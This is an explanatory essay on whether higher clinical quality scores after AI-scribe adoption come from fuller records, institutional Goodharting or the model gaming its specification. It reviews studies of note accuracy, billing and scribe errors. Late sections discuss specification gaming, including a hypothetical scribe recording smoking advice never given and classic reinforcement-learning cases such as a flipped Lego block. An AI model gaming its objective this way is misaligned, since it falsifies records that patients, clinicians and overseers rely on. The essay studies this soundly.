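# Higher quality scores from AI-drafted clinical notes: is the model gaming its specification, or is the institution gaming its measures?

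## How an AI-drafted note can raise a quality score

Health insurers and government programmes in the United States grade medical care with quality measures. Most of these are percentages, such as the share of smokers whom a clinician advised to quit. The only evidence of that advice is what the clinician wrote in the patient's record, so the percentage depends both on how often clinicians give the advice and on how reliably they record it. A measure that relies on the record in this way is a documentation-based quality measure.

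An AI scribe is software that records a visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of surveyed clinicians using AI tools for notes or medical coding rose from 21% to 28%, according to American Medical Association figures in GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office. A scribe changes how care is recorded, so a clinic that adopts one may see its quality scores rise while its clinicians treat patients exactly as before. People disagree about whether such a rise means that the AI model is meeting only the letter of its objective, that the institution is gaming its measures, or that the records now capture care that patients were already getting.

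### From a remark to a count

A hypothetical 58-year-old patient sees her doctor about her knee. She mentions in passing that she smokes half a packet a day, and the doctor advises her to stop, both for her lungs and for any future operation. The exchange takes twenty seconds, and a doctor typing up notes at seven in the evening might well leave it out.

With a scribe running, a microphone records the exchange and speech recognition transcribes it. A language model condenses the transcript into a note in the usual clinical form, with the line "Current smoker. Advised to stop smoking." under social history. The model may mistakenly omit the exchange as irrelevant to the knee, or include the line when the doctor gave no advice, perhaps because the patient mentioned that her daughter keeps telling her to quit. The doctor reads the draft, changes what she thinks is wrong and signs it, which makes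 the line her own statement about what she did.

A sentence in a signed note must be coded before it counts toward the score. According to GAO, medical coders read the visit summary and assign standard codes for the insurance claim. Software that suggests codes to them is already in wide use, and newer tools may assign codes on their own. *Preventive Care and Screening*, a specification from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets the 2026 rules for smoking advice. When a clinician screens a patient and identifies them as a tobacco user, the claim must carry code G9902, along with G9906 if the patient received help to stop or G9908 if they did not. The scored rate is the percentage of identified tobacco users who received help to stop.

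Counselling counts as an intervention even if it lasts three minutes or less. Medication also counts, but a brochure does not. CMS accepts brief counselling because there is good evidence that it helps people quit. But this means that one remark can determine whether a patient meets the measure, and a remark leaves no laboratory report or pharmacy bill.

Repeated visits also give errors more chances to count, because a patient needs to qualify only once. CMS requires at least one submission per patient in the year, and if a clinician sends several, it uses the most advantageous code. Suppose a scribe wrongly recorded advice to quit smoking at 3% of visits, independently each time, and nobody caught it. A smoker who had four visits and was never advised to quit would then have about an 11% chance of counting as advised (1 − 0.97⁴).

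Electronic reporting eliminates the claim form but keeps the codes. eCQI Resource Center's *Preventive Care and Screening* defines a version of the same measure for electronic records, using fixed lists of codes called value sets. The *ECDS Description* from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private non-profit that writes measures for health plans, similarly requires structured data in standard layouts for its electronic reporting method. Plans may use facts abstracted from medical records if they store them in structured form. Information in a note's prose can therefore count toward a measure, but only after a person or program converts it into structured data.

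NCQA requires an audit of all the data, but an auditor who compared the code with the signed note would find that they matched even where the note was wrong. The recording could show whether the note was right, but GAO points out that some tools do not store recordings or transcripts. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the National Quality Forum has drafted guidance on quality measures that use AI to extract data from clinical notes, so the gap between the text of a note and what gets counted may also narrow.

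### Who sets the measures, and what depends on them

Health plans report their performance through NCQA's set of measures, the Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set (HEDIS). NCQA's *HEDIS MY 2026* (2025) announced a new tobacco measure with two rates, one for screening people aged 12 and over and one for giving identified tobacco users counselling or medication. It replaces a measure based on a patient survey. NCQA made the change because the survey covered only adults who currently used tobacco and did not capture screening. But the switch also means the measure now relies on a record that passes through the clinic's software, which patients' survey answers, though subject to forgetting, did not. NCQA also aims by 2029 to end the "hybrid" method, in which plans retrieve and review a sample of patients' charts.

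The new measure is too recent to be included in NCQA's 2026 ratings of health plans, which use 2025 data, but the incentives around HEDIS are older and broader. According to Healthix, a health information exchange in New York, CMS gives health plans incentives to perform well on HEDIS measures, and the plans in turn reward physician practices.

The largest sums are in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays to cover its beneficiaries. CMS rates these plans from one to five stars on about 40 measures. Four stars or more raises a plan's benchmark, the most that the government will pay per enrollee, usually by five percentage points. *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion on the Medicare Advantage Quality* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, estimates that these bonuses will cost at least $13.4 billion in 2026 and finds that 68% of enrollees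 are in plans that qualify. CMS recalculates the thresholds for each measure every year. Largely because of such changes, the number of contracts with at least four stars fell from 261 to 209 in a year. The thresholds depend on how plans in general score, so fuller records at some plans can cause others to lose a star.

The list of measures is also changing. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) removes 11 measures, many of them administrative, and adds one for depression screening and follow-up, starting with care provided in 2027.

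Individual clinicians who bill Medicare directly receive a score from 0 to 100 under the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS). Quality measures make up 30% of the score for 2026, according to HFMA's *CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary Part III* (2025). A score above 75 raises the clinician's payment on each claim, and a score below 75 lowers it, according to CMS's *2026 Small Practices Quick Start Guide*. The adjustment can reach 9% in either direction and takes effect two years later, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. Clinicians normally report six quality measures, so smoking advice is worth about 5 of the 100 points, which is a small amount unless a practice's score is close to 75. The MIPS Value Pathways, which use narrower sets of measures, will replace traditional MIPS after the 2030 performance period, according to the reporting vendor MDinteractive.

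### Two routes to a higher score

In the smoking example, the note raises the score by increasing the numerator, the count of patients who received a service. A coder sees the advice in the note and assigns a code for it, which adds one patient to the count.

A note can also raise a score through risk adjustment, which corrects payments or outcome scores for how sick the patients are, based on their recorded diagnoses. Four of NCQA's new measures for 2026 use it. Each divides the number of unplanned hospital stays within 15 days of outpatient surgery, among patients aged 65 and over, by the number a statistical model predicts for such patients. Suppose there are 50 stays and the model predicts 50, a ratio of 1.0. If fuller notes then lead coders to list more chronic illnesses for the same patients, and the predicted number rises to 60, the ratio drops to 0.83 and the plan looks safer, although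 its patients have recovered no better.

Coding intensity is the number and severity of diagnoses that coders assign to a given group of patients. GAO warns that scribes and coding tools could raise health care costs by capturing more diagnoses and services than other methods do. Higher coding intensity also increases the quality bonus, because Medicare pays more for patients with higher risk scores. KFF assumes enrollees of average health in its $13.4 billion estimate. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, uses their actual risk scores and estimates about $16 billion.

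The two routes need different checks: whether the clinician provided the service counted in the numerator, and whether the patient has the disease recorded for risk adjustment. Only the first check matters for smoking advice, because NCQA's *Proposed New Measure for HEDIS MY 2026* (2025) specifies no risk adjustment.

Fuller recording can also lower a score. Kolinski (2025) explains in *Understanding ECDS Reporting* that a diagnosis in the health record can bring a patient into the measured group even if it never appeared on a claim. Similarly, NCQA's *FAQ Directory* (2026) confirms that clinicians need not use a standard question to establish tobacco use, so a casual remark about smoking may be enough to put a patient in the measured group. If her doctor then gives no advice, the clinic's percentage falls.

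A note can raise the score on some measures much more than on others. The table draws on Arizona Care Network's *Quality Handbook* (2026), a guide for physicians in one network, and, for the medication list, on CMS's *2026 Cross Cutting Quality Measures*.

| Measure | Evidence that counts | What a drafted note can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| List of current medications | The clinician's attestation of having documented the list | Nearly everything |
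| Help to stop smoking | A code for counselling or medication | The basis for the counselling code |
| Eye exam for patients with diabetes | A note giving the date and result of an eye specialist's exam, or reviewed retinal images | The note, if someone states the details during the visit |
| Blood pressure control | A numeric reading below 140/90 | A reading spoken aloud, including one from the patient's own electronic monitor |
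| Blood sugar test for patients with diabetes | A dated numeric result | A copy of the result, open to checking against the laboratory's report |
| Chlamydia screening; kidney evaluation | Laboratory results | Very little |
| Beta-blockers after a heart attack | Prescription data covering 180 days | Nothing towards the numerator, though a documented contraindication can exclude the patient |

It matters most whether someone outside the consulting room produces independent evidence. A mistaken line about a test or prescription would conflict with the laboratory's or pharmacy's own data, but when a note records advice, only the patient, apart from the clinician, can say whether it was given.

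### The arithmetic of a rise

For a service that either happened or did not, the score is:

**score = P(recorded | done) × P(done) + P(recorded | not done) × P(not done)**

P(done) is the proportion of patients who received the service. P(recorded | done) is the chance that the service is counted when the patient received it, and P(recorded | not done) is the chance that it is counted when the patient did not. "Recorded" covers the whole path from the draft through the signature to the code.

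A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients who smoke, and its doctors advise 600 of them to stop. Before the clinic adopts an AI scribe, its quality measure counts 70% of the patients who were advised and 2% of those who were not. With the scribe, those rates rise to 95% and 10%, although the doctors still advise the same 600 people.

| | Before the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Advised, and in the count | 420 | 570 |
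| Advised, but missing from the count | 180 | 30 |
| Not advised, but in the count | 8 | 40 |
| Not advised, and not in the count | 392 | 360 |
| **Score** | **42.8%** | **61.0%** |

The score has risen by 18.2 points, but care has not changed. The whole rise is quality-measure inflation, meaning a rise in a score without a matching rise in the care it stands for. The term does not imply wrongdoing, because most of the rise is innocent. Better capture, the recording of real care that used to go unrecorded, accounts for 15.0 points (150 patients). The other 3.2 points (32 patients) are additional false credit, which comes from records of care that nobody gave.

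The new score, 61.0%, is also very close to the true rate of 60%, but this is because its errors largely cancel. The count misses 30 patients who had advice and includes 40 who did not. If the scribe had captured real advice just as well but left the false rate at 2%, the score would have been 57.8%, which is further from 60% even though every patient's entry would be at least as accurate. A score near the true rate is therefore weak evidence that the records are accurate.

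Individual patients' records have become much more accurate. The number of smokers whose records are wrong fell from 188 to 70, but the number recorded as having had advice they never received rose from 8 to 40. Payers and clinics keep lists of care gaps, which are services that their data show as due but not yet recorded. A false entry closes the gap, so nobody gets a prompt to raise smoking with those 40 patients again that year.

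The change in recording distorts comparisons most, both over time and between clinics. An analyst who assumed that the clinic still recorded as it used to would conclude from the 61.0% score that doctors now advise about 87% of smokers, up from 60%. A neighbouring clinic with no scribe and the old recording rates could advise 80% of its smokers and score 56.4%, which is lower than the score of the clinic that advises 60%. A real decline could also go unnoticed, because with the scribe in place the share of smokers who get advice could fall to about 39% before the score dropped below its old level.

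The score also doesn't show how much of it comes from real advice and how much from false entries. If capture of real advice had stayed at 70% and the rate of false entries had risen to 47.5%, the clinic would also have reached 61.0%, and the whole increase would have been false credit. Telling these cases apart requires independent evidence of what happened in a sample of visits, from recordings, observers or patients. GAO finds few independent studies of how accurate these tools are.

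### What would count as gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving its purpose. AI researchers use the term for cases such as a program that learns to collect points in a racing game by driving in circles. An AI scribe would be gaming its specification if it wrote "advised to stop smoking" because lines like that satisfy whatever standard its developers trained or instructed it to meet, whether or not the doctor gave the advice.

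Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to push it up. Institutional Goodharting occurs when a clinic, health system or insurer raises a measure that earns it a reward, in ways that weaken the measure's link to the underlying care. The model could transcribe faithfully throughout while the organisation decides which prompts appear on the screen and which lines coders look for.

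Both explanations require optimisation pressure, which is any process that keeps or repeats outputs because they score better on some criterion. Training can exert this pressure on a model, and so can a vendor that retains the features its customers' revenue departments like. A doctor also exerts it, perhaps unintentionally, by deleting unflattering errors from a draft and leaving flattering ones. The arithmetic doesn't show whether this pressure was present. Without it, a scribe that makes random mistakes will still produce some false credit, and better capture requires only a good microphone and a competent summary.

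When a clinic's score rises but its care has not changed, we need to know how much of the rise comes from more complete documentation, and whether the model's training, the vendor's design, the clinician's editing or the organisation's rewards favoured notes that produced the rest.

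## The view that records are catching up with care

Hospitals, scribe vendors and some researchers argue that there is little or no gaming, because scribes now write down much of the work that clinicians used to leave out of their notes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy clinicians omit longstanding conditions, understate how complex their decisions were and skip details that the coding rules require. They think increases in coded work after a scribe arrives often reflect these details, although they also warn of an arms race between providers and payers. A cancer surgeon at Riverside Health in Virginia says, in a case study from her scribe's vendor, Abridge, that the software picks up secondary diagnoses that she discussed with the patient but "would not necessarily have charted on my own".

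The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, adds reasons why codes would rise even if scribes changed nothing: the population is ageing, simpler cases have moved out of hospital, and the coding rules have changed. It also cites a rise of about 5% from 2019 to 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, which measures how ill their patients are on average. But hospitals calculate that index from coded diagnoses, so it would also rise if they coded the same kinds of patients more intensively.

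### Notes before scribes

Researchers compared notes with direct evidence of the visit long before AI scribes existed. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues reviewed 15 reports of such comparisons in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009). In one of them, Wilson and McDonald (1994) taped consultations with 16 general practitioners in Nottinghamshire, England, and compared 516 of the tapes with the patients' records. The records contained only 31% of the smoking advice and 29% of the alcohol advice on the tapes, but 83% of the blood pressure checks. False entries for advice were very rare. When a tape contained no smoking advice, 99% of the records contained none either.

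On these figures, more accurate recording alone could raise a clinic's score a great deal. Suppose the hypothetical clinic whose doctors advise 600 of its 1,000 smokers recorded advice as the Nottinghamshire doctors did. It would count 186 of those 600 patients and 4 of the other 400, and would score 19%. A scribe that recorded every conversation perfectly would raise the score by 41 points, to 60%. American clinics today probably have less to gain from better recording, because their software prompts doctors about smoking and payers reward the entry, so their scores start higher.

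The other comparisons in the review also show that records understated care. Among 128 family doctors in Ohio, the share of services recorded ranged from 8% for diet advice to 92% for laboratory tests. Other researchers used standardised patients, who are actors trained to present with a set complaint. In three comparisons, quality scores based on the doctors' records were 66%, 54% and 46%, while scores based on the actors' reports were 76%, 68% and 62%. Advice was especially under-recorded, so a device that listens to the conversation can add most there.

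Later studies also found many entries for things that had not happened. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 doctors in the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system and compared 105 notes with the recordings. The notes left out 455 findings, as the better-capture view would predict, but they also included 181 that never took place. On balance, the notes justified too much payment. Based on the notes, 40 visits qualified for level 4, the second-highest of five billing levels, but only 23 qualified based on the recordings. A perfectly accurate scribe would therefore have added hundreds of missing findings and still reduced what these doctors could bill.

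False entries were even more common in emergency departments. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers shadow nine trainee doctors through 180 visits. They told the doctors it was a time-and-motion study. Recordings of the visits confirmed 38.5% of the body systems the doctors documented asking about, and the observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented examinations they could check. More than half of the notes contained a blanket statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. When they ignored that statement, the confirmed share of systems rose to 54.2%.

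Most of the unconfirmed text had little to do with why the patient had come. When patients had abdominal or urinary complaints, the observers confirmed only 6 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat, but 52 of 55 examinations of the abdomen and genital area. Human scribes helped with about half of the 180 notes, and accuracy was much the same with and without them. The study was too small to detect a modest difference, but it gives no reason to think that having a second person in the room to write the note makes it accurate.

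A separate team filmed 49 VA visits and also found both kinds of error in the notes (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*). Only 15 notes fully covered the medical problems that patients themselves had raised. Nearly half referred to something that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The researchers suspected templates, which insert standard text whether or not the doctor has checked it.

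Omissions therefore tend to arise because doctors forget or skip remarks made in conversation, and false entries because their software fills in routine questions and examinations. A scribe that works from a recording could in principle correct both. The Nottinghamshire tapes suggest that this would greatly raise the score for advice given in passing. However, an accurate scribe could lower the score for anything that a template already fills in.

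### Billing since scribes arrived

Since scribes arrived, researchers and vendors have mostly measured billing. Riverside Health analysed 65 clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia system sees improved clinician, patient experiences with Abridge partnership*. After they began using the scribe, their work relative value units, a measure of effort and skill that helps determine what doctors earn, rose by 11%. Diagnoses in hierarchical condition categories, the groups of illnesses that raise a patient's risk score, rose by 14% per visit. Abridge published the figures and attributes the increases to more complete documentation. Its chief executive, Shiv Rao, told MedCity News (2025) that "you get compensated for the care that you document that you deliver."

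Other early adopters report similar changes. Dai and colleagues cite a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Sharp HealthCare in San Diego reported 3.5% to 6% more work relative value units per visit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge*. That result comes from a report by Abridge, which has an interest in showing that its product pays for itself. None of these increases shows whether the extra diagnoses were correct.

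Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* argues that billing levels rose because records now capture more of the care doctors provide. The analytics company examined insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. The share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80%. Trilliant thinks that doctors used to undercode, either because their notes were thin or because they feared prosecution for overbilling. It considers fraud unlikely because such similar increases at unrelated systems would require some kind of conspiracy.

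That argument is weak. Health systems that buy similar software and face the same payment rules can move in the same direction without conspiring, and notes can overstate care without anyone committing fraud. Scribes' contribution to the rise is also unclear. Trilliant had no comparison group, and its data begin years before most scribe adoption. In 2021, new rules based the billing level on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the length of the visit, with less weight on the history and examination. Trilliant's earlier research found that the second-highest code for established patients also rose nationally, from 38.5% to 45.0% of physician office visits between 2018 and 2023.

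A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) does have a comparison group. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these doctors, 698 adopted one of two commercial scribes. The researchers compared changes in adopters' billing with changes in other doctors' billing over the same weeks, which removes fixed differences between doctors and trends that affected everyone.

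Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units per week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits, increases of 5.8% and 2.8% according to UCSF. About half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients. The rest amounts to roughly 3% more per visit, much less than Riverside's 11%, although the two analyses used slightly different units. The extra billing was worth about $3,044 per doctor per year at Medicare's rates.

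Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims. This is only mildly reassuring, because a claim can match a note that is wrong. The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, and all worked for one health system. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the extra units came from more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the care justified). The Providence health system also saw billing rise immediately, without more patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. The article attributes the rise to more services per patient, but it could also come from coding the same services more fully.

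### A diagnosis that outran its treatment

Claims data can help show whether patients really had the illnesses in their records, because hospitals also bill for treating some of those illnesses. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, written for Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They looked at anaemia from blood loss among women giving birth, a diagnosis that can raise the payment for the whole hospital stay, and checked how many women received a blood transfusion, a common treatment for it. The table separates hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30% from the rest.

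| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: coded anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: coded anaemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growing hospitals, coded anaemia rose by 8.3 points and transfusions by 0.4. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that coding became more intense while care stayed much the same. The figures are strong evidence against the idea that patients became sicker. If three times as many women had really developed anaemia of the same severity, transfusions should have roughly tripled, to about 2.5%.

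But the figures are less damaging to the better-capture view, which holds that these women were anaemic all along and doctors had not recorded it. If so, recorded diagnoses should rise while treatment stays flat. The fast-growing hospitals also began with half as much coded anaemia as the others, which suggests they had been missing cases. The other hospitals recorded about 7.5 cases of anaemia for each transfusion at the end of the period. At that ratio, the fast-growing hospitals would have reached about 9%, so catching up could explain roughly 5 of the 8.3 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes the other hospitals were recording anaemia correctly.

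RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* questions using transfusion to test whether the anaemia was real. Doctors may treat milder cases with iron instead. The insurers' audit is therefore more informative. At one hospital system, coded anaemia rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2024. One of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers had its own obstetrician review cases and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of admissions had anaemia that met the criteria, and better recording could account for less than 2 percentage points of a rise of more than 20.

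However, the insurer chose that hospital system because it was an extreme case, and insurers pay less when a diagnosis fails an audit. A provider-side expert quoted in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) attributes the growth in hospital coding to more accurate documentation. AHA points out that some of the insurers that accuse hospitals of exaggerating illness describe their own members as sicker when it affects the insurers' revenue.

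The analysis also does not isolate the effect of scribes, because Wennberg and colleagues did not compare hospitals that used them with hospitals that did not. They note that coding rose while hospitals were adopting AI, and they list vendors' press releases. Over the same period, hospitals were also buying software that searches finished records for diagnoses to bill. That software could have produced the whole rise even if the notes had not changed.

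### More symptoms, less treatment

The most troubling result for the better-capture view comes from *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026). They studied notes from annual primary care visits at two New England hospital systems, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, over the two years to February 2025. They randomly sampled four kinds of visit: with an AI scribe, with a human scribe, with no scribe during the same period, and from before the AI scribe arrived. They matched the visits one to one on patients' social and clinical characteristics, which gave them 20,302 notes, about 5,000 of each kind.

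The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, read every note and estimate the level of psychiatric symptoms in six domains from a research framework that covers areas such as mood, thinking and sleep. In all six, GPT-4o estimated higher levels in the notes drafted by the AI scribe than in those of any other group, including notes written with human scribes.

They then looked at whether the doctor had acted on a psychiatric problem, which they defined as making a referral, recording a new diagnosis or prescribing an antidepressant. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of such an intervention were 17% lower at visits with an AI scribe than at visits without a scribe in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). If 100 of every 1,000 visits without a scribe led to an intervention, about 84 of every 1,000 visits with an AI scribe would.

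This closely fits quality-measure inflation. A clinic graded on how thoroughly it recorded psychiatric symptoms would have scored better with the scribe, even though its doctors would have appeared less likely to act on those symptoms. By contrast, the depression measure that CMS is adding to its Medicare Advantage ratings covers follow-up as well as screening, so a clinic could not do well on all of it just by recording more symptoms. However, a model estimated the study's symptom levels from the notes, and they were not a quality measure.

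Better capture can easily explain the extra symptoms. A patient at an annual check-up may mention sleeping badly, and a doctor who types her own note may leave it out because she does not plan to act on it, while the scribe includes it. But if the scribe only changed what was written down, doctors should have treated the same number of patients as before, so better capture alone does not explain the lower odds of treatment.

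The scribes may have changed how doctors behaved. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports that Castro and colleagues suggest automatic notes may make clinicians less active in general, and compare this with pilots who lose proficiency after the introduction of autopilot. A doctor may think less about "low mood for three weeks" when she skims it in a finished draft than when she has to write it herself. If this is right, the harm goes beyond a misleading record. Patients are losing care while their notes improve, and a scribe can cause this harm even if every line of its draft is true.

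The groups may also have differed from the start. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use scribes, and those who chose to use one may already have been less inclined to prescribe antidepressants, or may have used it with different patients. Matching can only remove differences the researchers could measure, and Psychiatric News mentions unmeasured differences between patients as a possible explanation. Only 5% of the patients had at least moderate depression on a standard questionnaire, so a small difference between the groups in how many patients were depressed could affect the result.

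The way the researchers measured treatment also matters, because they counted a new diagnosis as an intervention, and a diagnosis is itself an entry in the record. Some doctors may have felt that a full note made a separate diagnosis code unnecessary, which would lower the count without changing what they did for the patient. A change in the conclusion's wording fits this concern. The preprint, *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care*, referred to a lower likelihood of "acting on psychiatric symptoms", while the published version refers to "documented management". Fewer prescriptions would be harder to explain this way, because patients need a prescription to get an antidepressant.

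Less treatment is also not always worse. Many people who mention low mood or poor sleep at a check-up don't need a drug or a referral, and some doctors may have used the time saved on typing to talk with them instead. The study did not track how the patients fared.

The study is weak evidence that AI and human scribes have different effects. At visits with a human scribe, the odds of an intervention were about the same as without a scribe (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.11). Since a human scribe also relieves the doctor of writing, this seems to point to something specific to the AI, but the confidence intervals for AI and human scribes overlap considerably.

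Castro and colleagues also did not check the notes against recordings, so their results do not show that the scribe invented any symptoms. Treatment could have fallen even if the notes were entirely accurate. The study does show that fuller records can accompany less treatment, so it is risky to take them as a sign of better care.

### Errors in the drafts

If scribes only recorded what happened, their drafts would contain no false entries. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collecting 565 unedited notes. The consultations included recorded British and American visits and some scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and a second stage tried to refute each one that seemed important. Of 5,898 possible errors, 618 remained.

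At least one of these errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Many involved allergies, medication or an invented patient identity. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic might have supplied names and dates. Excluding errors in such details lowers the rate to 24.8%. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed separate samples of the remaining errors and confirmed 32 of 33.

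Some errors were of the type that produces false credit. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the draft included an examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly withdrawn it. A scribe that records a withdrawn treatment as given can presumably do the same with an offer of help to stop smoking.

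The rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer more lenient instructions about what to accept as an error, the share of candidate errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had at least one error. Comparing their 31.3% with the 90% of notes with errors in the 2020 VA study therefore doesn't show that scribes are three times as accurate as doctors.

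Direct comparisons are less favorable to AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a vendor's staff (Palm and colleagues, 2025) in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. They also cite Reddy and colleagues (2026), who gave five standard cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. The human note-takers may have been more careful than a tired doctor at the end of a clinic, but these results make it hard to assume that AI scribes remove more false entries than they introduce.

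Scribes also leave things out. In most of the audits that Fox and colleagues review, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, although the share in their own census was 23%. The better-capture view holds only if scribes omit less than doctors do. That may not be hard for brief advice, since little of it appeared in the Nottinghamshire records. But none of these audits reports separately on smoking advice or other counselling that quality measures count. All but one used simulated, scripted or previously recorded visits, or tested a general chatbot instead of a scribe. In the exception, doctors assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

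### The missing evidence on quality scores

None of these studies compared HEDIS results, Medicare star ratings or MIPS scores before and after clinics adopted scribes. Most research on scribes has been about doctors' workload. The main outcome in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial of 238 doctors, was time spent writing notes. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports that a study of five academic health systems found savings of about 13 to 16 minutes per eight-hour session but did not assess note quality or patients' outcomes. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review that found the methods of 23 studies generally weak, even on workload.

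The billing results apply only partly to quality scores. Extra diagnoses like those Riverside reported could make a clinic's patients look sicker and so improve its risk-adjusted outcomes. But a visit's billing level does not affect measures such as the share of smokers who received help, and none of these studies counted counselling codes. Scribes plausibly raise such measures, given how much advice doctors used to leave out of their notes, but the size of the effect is unknown.

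The closest evidence comes from England and predates AI scribes. In April 2004 the National Health Service began paying general practices to record that they had offered advice on quitting to smokers with certain chronic illnesses. Szatkowski, McNeill and colleagues compared the records of about two million patients with large surveys that asked people whether they had received such advice (*A comparison of patient recall of smoking cessation advice with advice recorded*, 2011). The share of all patients with advice on record rose from 1.2% in 2000 to 10.9% in 2009, mostly between 2003 and 2005.

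In 2004, the records and patients' memories roughly agreed on how often patients were advised to quit smoking. By 2008, the records showed much more advice than patients remembered, and the share who remembered advice had grown only from 6.6% to 8.3%. Recorded advice tripled in the year after the payments began, but prescriptions for nicotine replacement and bupropion, a drug that helps people quit, did not increase.

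Part of this rise probably came from better recording, because earlier records had missed so much. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest several reasons why the records might then have come to show more advice than patients remembered. Doctors may have recorded mentions of smoking too brief for patients to think of as advice, or offers that patients turned down. They may also have recorded offers they never made. Patients may have forgotten advice over a year, and fewer than half of those surveyed replied. But patients can also overstate the advice they get. In the studies that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, only about half of the patients who reported smoking advice had received it according to the tapes. If patients in the English surveys also tended to overreport, the gap between the records and the advice doctors gave was even wider than it looked.

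## The view that the model is gaming its specification

English general practices recorded more smoking advice than their patients remembered years before AI scribes existed, so a score can run ahead of care without any AI. A scribe adds another possible cause, which is that the model itself produces the lines that the measure counts. The argument for blaming the model has three premises and a conclusion:

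1. The note meets the literal terms of the quality measure, for example because it records advice to stop smoking.
2. The doctor did not give that advice.
3. Something steered the model's output towards those terms.
4. Therefore the model is gaming its specification.

The argument applies only to false credit, because recording real advice isn't gaming. At the hypothetical clinic, that leaves the 32 extra patients whose notes meet the measure by recording advice they never received. The dispute is over whether the scribe steered toward that result. It may simply have mistaken the daughter's pleas for the doctor's advice. Such a mistake earns credit by luck, and a scribe prone to it will presumably make other mistakes that lose credit.

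### Two readings of the definition

A widely used definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Specification gaming* defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition doesn't mention steering, and taken alone it would cover even a lucky mistake. But their examples all involve a reward, or at least a wish, that someone or something fulfils in the wrong way.

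One example is a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers without learning the material. If a student can game a specification, so can a doctor or a clinic. On this broad reading, the English practices were gaming theirs if they recorded offers of help that they never made. Specification gaming around quality measures is then fairly easy to show, but that doesn't mean the model is doing it.

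Most of the other examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, people judged from camera images whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. In both cases, developers had set an objective and training pushed the program towards it.

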